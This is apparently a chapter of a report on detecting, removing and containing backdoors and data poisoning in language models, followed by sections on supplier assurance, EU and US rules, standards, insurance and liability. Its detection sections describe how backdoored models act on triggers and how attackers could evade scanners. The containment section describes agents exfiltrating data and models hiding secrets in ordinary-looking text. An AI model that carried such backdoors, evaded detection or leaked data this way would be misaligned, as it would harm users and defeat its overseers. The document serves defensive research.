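The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 avoids most of the guessing by getting the model to reveal candidates for the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message in its chat format, and lets it write what follows. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. Backdoored models often respond with examples from their poisoned training data, trigger included.
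2. **Find repeated fragments.** A program groups similar outputs and looks for short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten pieces with the most suspicious scores.
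4. **Test the finalists.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten pieces, and flags the model if any piece changes the answers enough.

The scoring step combines three measurements. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. Another is the entropy of the output, which a trigger tends to lower. The remaining measurement shows how unlikely the model's usual answer has become:

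divergence score = (1 ÷ (S × log V)) × Σ log p(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model normally produces for the question, p is the probability it gives each of them when the candidate is present, and V is the size of its vocabulary. The score falls as the usual answer becomes less likely.

The scanner often needs only part of a trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between model size and how much was needed.

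#### How well it worked

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. Two other scanners did worse on all four model families in a comparison. Most misses occurred because the trigger was absent from the repeated fragments or didn't make the final ten.

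The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On a hub with two million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 20,000 false alarms.

A clean scan is useful to a company checking one download. The scanner missed 6 of the 47 backdoored models, or about 13%. If the company initially put the chance that its model contained a backdoor of the kind tested at 1%, a clean scan would lower that to about 0.13%. It would be much weaker evidence that the model had no other kind of backdoor.

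#### What it may miss

The scanner needs a model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model offered only as an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with one fixed response. It also says the scanner may miss triggers that a model's owner inserted to identify copies, and hasn't been tried on models that handle images or sound. The team planted all its own backdoors by supervised fine-tuning and used fixed strings as triggers. An attacker could train a backdoor to ignore incomplete triggers, which would make it harder to find.

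The method is meant to work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step needs a way to recognise a suspicious change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences, which checks whether answers to different questions become alike, and another for insecure code. Detecting an agent that uploads files after a trigger might require a third. They say that users could add such measures.

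### A challenge and an alternative

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, questioned whether backdoored models leak enough for the scanner to work. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to respond with a villain's lines whenever a user showed obsessive enthusiasm for a particular series of novels. When they let the model write freely 512 times, only one sample was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about one of the books and wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

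This warning is fair, but Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's sampling step, with one setting instead of 510, and stopped each sample after 30 tokens. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in countless ways, so the later steps had no fixed string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues had already said that their tests didn't cover such triggers.

The alternative that Haselhorst and colleagues propose compares the suspect model with one that the tester believes is clean:

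1. Take a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal calculations closely match the suspect's.
3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the calculations differ.

For each prompt x, the simplest score adds up the distances between the two models' internal states at every layer:

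score(x) = Σ |h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)|

The ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

The team used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the model with the villain's lines, the group about the novels ranked first, although none of its prompts met the backdoor's condition. A tester could have worked out from this roughly what to look for. Across eight backdoored models, groups related to the backdoor ranked well above chance. However, the test was easier than a real search because the team had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They did so because they expected any large collection to include similar prompts.

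The method depends heavily on the clean model. When that model came from a different family, hardly any relevant groups appeared in the top ten. The method also helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts resemble it. It therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which is best at fixed strings. The two can also work together, since the new score ranked the single relevant sample second among the 512.

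An attacker who knows about the comparison could try to hide the backdoor by training the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. In the one example Haselhorst and colleagues tried, this weakened the backdoor, reducing its success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the settings.

Triggers based on meaning remain difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct them from a model's internal calculations when they already knew the planted behaviour, and succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

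### Removing a backdoor

Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily show a defender what to change. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, yet turning those features off rarely stopped the language switch.

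Features at another point in the model, where each layer's results accumulate, did control the switch to French. Turning off a selected group of them reduced switching by up to 79 percentage points. The team could check each feature's effect because it knew the trigger. A defender facing an unknown backdoor can't do this directly.

#### Pruning

Pruning removes or weakens selected parts of a model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The method first searches for strings that make the model comply. These strings are usually meaningless and unlike the attacker's trigger, but they work about as well.

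The method then measures each neuron's average activity with such a string (A_trigger) and without it (A_normal). It selects neurons whose activity rises by more than a fixed amount η and by more than a fixed proportion λ:

A_trigger − A_normal > η and (A_trigger − A_normal) ÷ A_normal > λ

In some parts of the model, it also selects neurons whose activity changes sign. It then shrinks the weights of the selected neurons, which make up about 0.1% of the total. These are the attack success rates afterwards, averaged over four types of attack and measured with the attackers' own triggers:

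| Model | No defence | Ordinary pruning | Fine-tuning | Targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 82.4% | 20.9% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.1% | 37.0% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 30.0% | 25.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% | 32.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 64.6% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Average | 65.2% | 29.9% | 22.6% | 2.5% |

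Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoors in three models but left the attacks working more than half the time in the other two, so its average looks mediocre. Targeted pruning was more consistent, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. However, Li and colleagues built the search around harmful requests, so a backdoor that makes the router assistant recommend an insecure setting would need a different search.

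#### Planting a second backdoor

Bouger and colleagues suggested that a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing an unknown one too. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) later tested this idea more directly in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, also using backdoors that unlock harmful answers. They fine-tuned a poisoned model on 200 examples with a trigger of their own, then on 200 examples that taught it to refuse when that trigger appeared.

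In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this cut the unknown backdoor's success rate from 84% to 1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on refusals cut it to 58%. When the unknown trigger was a writing style instead of a string, this cut the rate from 93% to 7%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 88%. Each figure comes from only 99 test prompts. The Llama model's general quality didn't suffer, but a Mistral model's score on a standard test fell from about 4.6 to 4.0 out of 10 in one case.

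The likely reason is that different triggers activate the same mechanism inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the model's internal state and compared the directions of these changes, with a similarity of 1 meaning the directions were identical. In the middle and later layers, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types.

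The defender therefore has to know what the unknown backdoor does. Planting and removing a backdoor that added an insult to the model's answers did not reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers. Bouger and colleagues also found that backdoors with a different effect often survive. A defender could plant and remove several kinds, but that would take more resources and might damage the model. Iwahana and colleagues haven't tested the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to resist it.

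Both research teams could measure how well their methods worked because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. The router company could apply either method to its downloaded model, but it couldn't measure the attack success rate before or after.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may find more backdoors, but they can't find all of them efficiently if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Under that condition, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that there are backdoors that no efficient method can detect. A method is efficient, roughly, if the amount of computation it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper's two main results rest on different assumptions.

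The more general result covers testers who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and, if it finds one, makes the model give the attacker's answer. Without the attacker's private key, finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original would require forging a signature. The result assumes that secure signature schemes exist. Nobody has proved this, but most internet security relies on it.

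Changing one character makes a signature invalid, so a backdoor that requires one also won't respond to the inexact triggers that help Microsoft's scanner. Someone who can read the model's weights and structure might still notice the added component, so this result doesn't rule out detection in an open-weight model.

The stronger result holds even when the tester can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that uses random Fourier features, in which the developer draws many of the model's numbers at random and trains only the last layer. A dishonest developer draws those numbers from a secretly altered distribution, then trains as usual. The tester cannot efficiently tell the altered numbers from honest ones, assuming that no efficient method can solve a certain problem related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The paper has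 a similar result, based on a different assumption, for a simple neural network with one layer of random weights.

Neither of these simple models resembles a modern language model, whose developers train all its layers. The results also assume that the attacker controls the training, so they don't cover someone who only places false pages on the web. The theorems rule out an efficient scanner that catches every possible backdoor. They don't show that the backdoors people plant by fine-tuning language models are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones it was tested on.

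A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The same paper shows that for some models that output a number, adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the outputs can remove the effect of a trigger. This is harder with text, since changing words at random can also change the question.

### Limiting what a deployed model can reach

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage. Matsuoka breaks the theft of data by an agent into five conditions, all of which have to hold:

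theft = access to a secret AND an active trigger AND authority to act AND a way out AND someone to receive the data

The router company can't control the trigger, because it doesn't know what the trigger is. It can control access, authority and outgoing connections, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Matsuoka compares four deployments in this way:

| Deployment | What a backdoor could still do |
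|---|---|
| A chat model with no tools or passwords | Mislead users, or reveal in its answers whatever it has in front of it |
| An agent in an isolated workspace, with no outside connection and a saved copy to restore | Destroy the contents of the workspace until somebody restores them |
| Many agents with shared memory, broad permissions and the same passwords | Act on many machines at once, then reinfect agents that the company has repaired |
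| Many agents with signed releases, checks on shared memory, narrow permissions and protected backups | Cause isolated failures |

The table is based on reasoning about each design, not on an experiment, but it explains why scanning the weights isn't enough. Someone can also plant a conditional instruction in an agent's stored memory after the scan. The restrictions in the last row apply whether the bad instruction came from the weights, memory or a web page.

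Software outside the model has to enforce limits on what an agent can do. In a test that Matsuoka cites, researchers spread a malicious message between agents. Even the most specific written warning to the agents lowered the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Running each agent in a temporary isolated environment, which kept it from changing the host machine's settings, lowered the rate to zero. A model may ignore an instruction such as "never contact outside servers", but a firewall blocks the connection even if the model tries to make it.

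Agents can also leak data through permitted channels. An agent that may send search requests to any website can put a customer's address in the request. Matsuoka also describes an experiment in which models hid short secrets in ordinary-looking text, and a receiver who knew the code recovered 87% of them. Blocking network access wouldn't stop this if the company publishes the text, so it is safer to keep the secret from the model.

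For the router assistant, this means a separate program should check which customer has logged in and fetch only that customer's tickets. A backdoor then can't expose other customers' details unless the assistant memorised them in training. If the assistant can also restart routers, the same program can limit it to the customer's own device and ask for confirmation. The company should keep its backups under an account that the assistant can't use.

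These limits can't stop the assistant from telling a customer to switch off the firewall, because giving advice is its job. The company could add a fixed rule that blocks any answer recommending this, but it can write such rules only for harms it has thought of.

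## Who vouches for data and models

The router company can't check everything, so it has to take a supplier's word for some things. Assurance is a supplier's statement that its product is sound, backed by evidence, money or both. Its value depends on what the supplier can know, what exactly the supplier promises, and who pays if the promise fails.

### What a supplier can know and promise

The Olmo team had about 9.7 billion web documents left after removing duplicates. Suppose 250 of them were poisoned, and the team wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading m documents at random. Then

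1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 9,700,000,000)ᵐ = 0.95

which gives m ≈ 116 million. At a minute per document, that is nearly 1,000 years of full-time work for one person, who would also have to recognise the poison on sight. A developer therefore can't honestly state that web text contains no poison, but it can make other promises.

| Promise | What the supplier has to know | When the promise fails |
|---|---|---|
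| We know of no compromised data | What its own staff have found | The supplier did know |
| We screened the data by this method, with these test results | What it did | It skipped the screening or misreported the results |
| The data contains no poison | The content of every document | Anyone finds poison |
| We will pay for losses that poison causes | Nothing about the data | The supplier can't or won't pay |

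A supplier that promises to pay for losses from poisoning is acting as an insurer. It can make that promise without inspecting the data or model, but it will charge more, and the buyer still has to show that poisoning caused the loss.

### Certificates about "known compromised data"

The NSA and its partners advise buyers to "strongly consider requiring a formal certification" that datasets and models are free from known compromised data. They also urge caution about using a base model whose developer can't give this assurance.

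The buyer wants training data with no compromised documents, but the certificate rules out only the ones the supplier knows about when it signs. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can sign truthfully, while one that has looked may first have to remove what it found. The wording therefore gives suppliers a reason not to look.

The agencies don't specify whose knowledge counts, how hard the supplier has to search, or whether it must tell buyers what it learns later. Lawyers face a similar problem when one company buys another, and they often define the seller's knowledge to include whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The router company could define "known" to cover anything a specified search would find, and require the supplier to report any poisoning it discovers in the following two years.

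The agencies ask more of people who compile datasets, who should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. For web data, they can only promise to have made an effort. The agencies concede elsewhere that filtering is "a best-effort endeavor" and say developers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence that those methods work.

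A developer could plant 1,000 harmless test documents in its raw data and report, for example, that its filters removed 900. That would be more useful to a buyer than the certificate because the buyer would know something about the filters, though not how well they catch poison unlike the test documents.

### Two official guides compared

The May 2025 sheet concerns data, while the March 2026 guidance covers the whole supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre is the guidance's main issuer, and New Zealand's NCSC-NZ also publishes it as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

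| | May 2025 sheet | March 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | The NSA, two other US agencies, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK | The Australian Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US |
| Intended readers | Organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure | Organisations that develop or deploy AI, including those that outsource nearly everything |
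| Main demands | Hashes, signed revisions, append-only records and supplier certification | Bills of materials, checks on vendors, incident reporting and security terms in contracts |
| Legal force | None, and the issuers offer no warranty | None, and the issuers accept no liability |

The later guidance, issued by NCSC-NZ and others, gives buyers questions to ask vendors, such as how they make sure nobody has tampered with their training data. It also suggests contract terms, including audit rights, limits on training with the customer's data, and a clear division of responsibilities. It doesn't repeat the call for certification.

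An audit right lets the buyer check for itself, so it is probably more useful than a certificate of what the supplier knows. But the router company downloaded its model for free and has no contract that could include an audit right. A small customer of a large AI company would also struggle to negotiate such a right. Both documents bind a supplier only if a buyer or regulator makes their recommendations compulsory, although a court might use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

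### The law in December 2026

#### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets security requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and medical devices. The main provision, *Article 15* (European Commission), requires these systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on their training data or pre-trained components. It names both data poisoning and model poisoning but sets no test that a system must pass.

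Accidental contamination comes under different rules. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly with or without an adversary. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and Article 10 requires training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

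| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

A maker can also keep selling an older system without meeting the new requirements if at least one unit lawfully reached the market before the relevant date, unless the maker significantly changes the design. Replacing a suspect base model to make the product safer might well count as such a change, and the maker could then have to meet the requirements in full.

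The router company's assistant isn't high-risk, so Article 15 won't apply to it even in 2028.

#### General-purpose models

Article 53 already requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to document how they obtained and filtered their training data, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Anthropic has published such a summary for Claude Opus 5.

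Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public don't have to provide the documentation or the information for other companies. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers of those models to test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Neither article mentions poisoning. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation, so a few hours of training on tickets wouldn't count.

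#### US procurement

The United States has no general law like this, but the federal government can set conditions for what it buys. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering supply-chain threats such as data poisoning. Contractors must follow the framework once the department puts it into their contracts.

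Civilian federal agencies no longer have to obtain attestations from suppliers that their software was developed securely. The White House budget office introduced the requirement in 2022 and withdrew it in January 2026, calling the process burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides what to ask for.

### NIST and ETSI standards

A standard can turn a general duty, such as resisting poisoning, into tasks an auditor can check. The May 2025 sheet cites a 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks and a 2021 report from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Both organisations have published newer documents. The 2026 guidance links the risks it describes to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, so a buyer can look up what each type of attack involves.

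NIST's SP 800-218A, from 2024, lists secure development practices for generative AI, including checking data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training and tracking where the data came from, when known. In August 2025, NIST proposed AI versions of its general catalogue of security controls, including one for companies that fine-tune predictive models and one for AI developers.

ETSI's EN 304 223, published in the winter of 2025–26, is more specific about web data. It recognizes that poisoned data will usually be discovered after training, if at all, so it says developers who use public data should record at least where each item came from, such as a page's address, and when they collected it. A developer could then check whether a page later reported as poisoned was in its training set. The standard also says developers should publish hashes of the model components they share.

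Following EN 304 223 doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. Only "harmonised" standards do that. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists just one as published, which covers quality management. The others, including one on cybersecurity, are still in development.

### What contracts and insurance cover

Open-weight models usually come with a licence that leaves the risk with the user. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many of them use, supplies the work "without warranties or conditions of any kind". Commercial AI companies often promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover harm from poisoned data or models. Google's "training data indemnity", for example, covers claims that its use of training data infringed someone's intellectual property. Commercial contracts often cap the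 supplier's liability at about a year's fees, which may be far less than the customer's loss.

#### Policies that cover poisoning

The law firm Reed Smith writes that traditional cyber policies have excluded risks from developing generative models. The insurer AXA XL (2024) began to offer an addition to its cyber policy that covers data poisoning for companies developing their own generative models. The addition covers manipulation of the training data in general, "not just the client's data", which matters because an attacker may have poisoned a public dataset without touching the client's systems.

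The cover excludes risks associated with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*. AXA XL's product sheet, *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, says that cover in any particular case depends on the policy's terms and the facts. The router company should ask in writing whether fine-tuning a downloaded model counts as developing its own.

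#### Policies that exclude AI

Some liability insurers are moving in the opposite direction. In January 2026 the body that drafts standard US policies introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed the Lloyd's insurance market an even broader "absolute exclusion", which removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The clause specifically lists products that contain AI and promises made by a customer-service chatbot. If the router company's liability policy had this clause and the assistant told a customer to switch off the firewall, the insurer could refuse a resulting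 claim whether or not anyone had poisoned the data.

Most insurers have taken no position on AI losses, according to research by RAND, a US policy institute, described in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). RAND used regulatory filings to identify the insurers that exclude AI losses and inferred that the rest were silent. A silent policy may still pay for an AI loss, but the customer may have to argue about it afterwards.

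#### Disputes over a poisoned model

Even an insurance policy that covers AI may not cover losses from data poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* recommends asking whether a policy applies when a company's own AI causes a loss and nobody can find an attacker. The question is important because poisoning is often hard to tell from an honest mistake. Many cyber policies also require a security failure on the policyholder's own systems, and a false web page that someone else collected may not qualify.

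The insurer's payout also depends on how claims are counted. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point out that repeated errors by an AI tool could count as one claim or many. Suppose a company's poisoned assistant gives 200 customers the same bad advice and each claims $20,000. The company's policy has a limit of $5 million and a deductible (the part the company pays itself) of $25,000 per claim. The insurer pays $3.975 million if the losses count as one claim, but nothing if they count separately, because each loss is below the deductible.

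Some cyber policies now set a lower limit for particular AI losses than for other losses, such as those from unauthorised use of a company's AI systems. Assured (2026), a cyber insurance firm, welcomes these limits because they confirm that such losses have some cover. A company with a large exposure still needs to check whether the amount is enough. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss that trigger different policies, without stating which policy would pay for each.

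### A hospital and a backdoored model

Suppose that in January 2027 a supplier sells an EU hospital an assistant that reads referral letters and suggests how urgently to see each patient. The supplier built the assistant by fine-tuning an open-weight model from a public hub. The model has a backdoor that makes the assistant mark an urgent case as routine when a letter contains the trigger. A patient gets treatment too late and suffers lasting harm.

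#### The model's maker and the hub

The model is freely licensed and below the threshold for systemic risk, so the AI Act required its maker to give the public a copyright policy and a training summary. The maker didn't have to give the supplier technical information, and the licence disclaimed any warranty. If the maker planted the backdoor, it may have committed a crime, and the disclaimer is unlikely to protect it. If the backdoor came from poisoned web pages, the maker could truthfully have certified that it knew of no compromised data.

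Its position may change in August 2028, when the makers of high-risk products will need written agreements with the companies that supply their AI components. The exemption for open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this requirement will work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its maker.

The hub didn't promise that the model was safe. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about and has no general duty to search for it. Once someone reports the backdoor convincingly, the hub must act quickly to keep that protection. The Act is less clear on whether the hub must warn everyone who has already downloaded the model.

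#### The supplier and the hospital

The supplier had the most responsibility because it chose the model and sold it for medical use. Such software normally counts as a medical device, and EU law already requires the supplier to manage security risks, obtain an independent assessment for all but the lowest-risk software, and report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient dies or their health seriously and unexpectedly worsens.

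The AI Act's poisoning rule doesn't apply to the supplier yet, and because of the grace period it may never apply to this version. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk rules don't apply directly, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains. The European Commission (2025) presents the wider package as a reform of medical device law. But under the July 2026 amendment, such devices are still fully subject to the Act.

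The injured patient has a stronger claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The supplier can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker, but in many countries it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. That argument will be harder if a published scanner would have found the backdoor.

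The hospital owed its patients reasonable care, which probably included having a clinician check the suggested priorities. EU cybersecurity law also requires larger hospitals to manage risks from their suppliers. To recover its own losses, the hospital has to rely on its contract with the supplier, because the EU's product liability directive compensates only individuals.

Most of the loss therefore falls on the supplier, which may have no practical way to recover it from the model's maker. Its liability insurance may exclude AI, and its cyber insurance probably excludes bodily injury. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the patient may have to pursue the hospital, and the hospital may recover nothing from the supplier. Before signing, the hospital should ask for proof of insurance that covers injuries caused by AI.

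### Should developers have to disclose their sources?

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that customers can trace a poisoned dataset to the affected models only if developers have said which data they used, which few do voluntarily. Outsiders can also search open data for problems the developer missed, as Zhang and colleagues did with FineWeb.

The law already requires some disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their datasets. Under the EU's template for training summaries, developers list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. Publishers can use this list to check whether a developer used their sites, but it is poorly suited to tracing poisoned data, because an attacker's small website or newly bought expired domain would probably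 be in the other 90%.

Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the California law partly on this ground. The concern is reasonable, as Meta's reaction to the Mercor breach showed. Developers also hold licensed and personal data that they may have no right to publish. But a list of sources reveals much less than the data itself, and a regulator can inspect the list without making it public.

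Cost is a weaker objection for web data. A page's address, collection time and hash take perhaps 120 bytes, so records for 10 billion pages would need about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Reconstructing the history of old datasets that passed through several companies without records would cost far more, so a rule could reasonably apply only to newly collected data.

Disclosure can also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues relied on published lists of addresses, and Graf and colleagues on published filters. Attackers already know that developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so naming those sources helps them little. Naming a small site that the developer plans to visit again is more dangerous.

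A compromise would be to publish a general summary, keep the full record confidential, and require developers to answer questions about particular documents or domains. When researchers reported a poisoned page, the hospital's supplier could ask whether its base model had been trained on that page. An attacker could use the same service to check whether a planted page had entered the training data, so developers would have to limit access to regulators, customers and vetted researchers.
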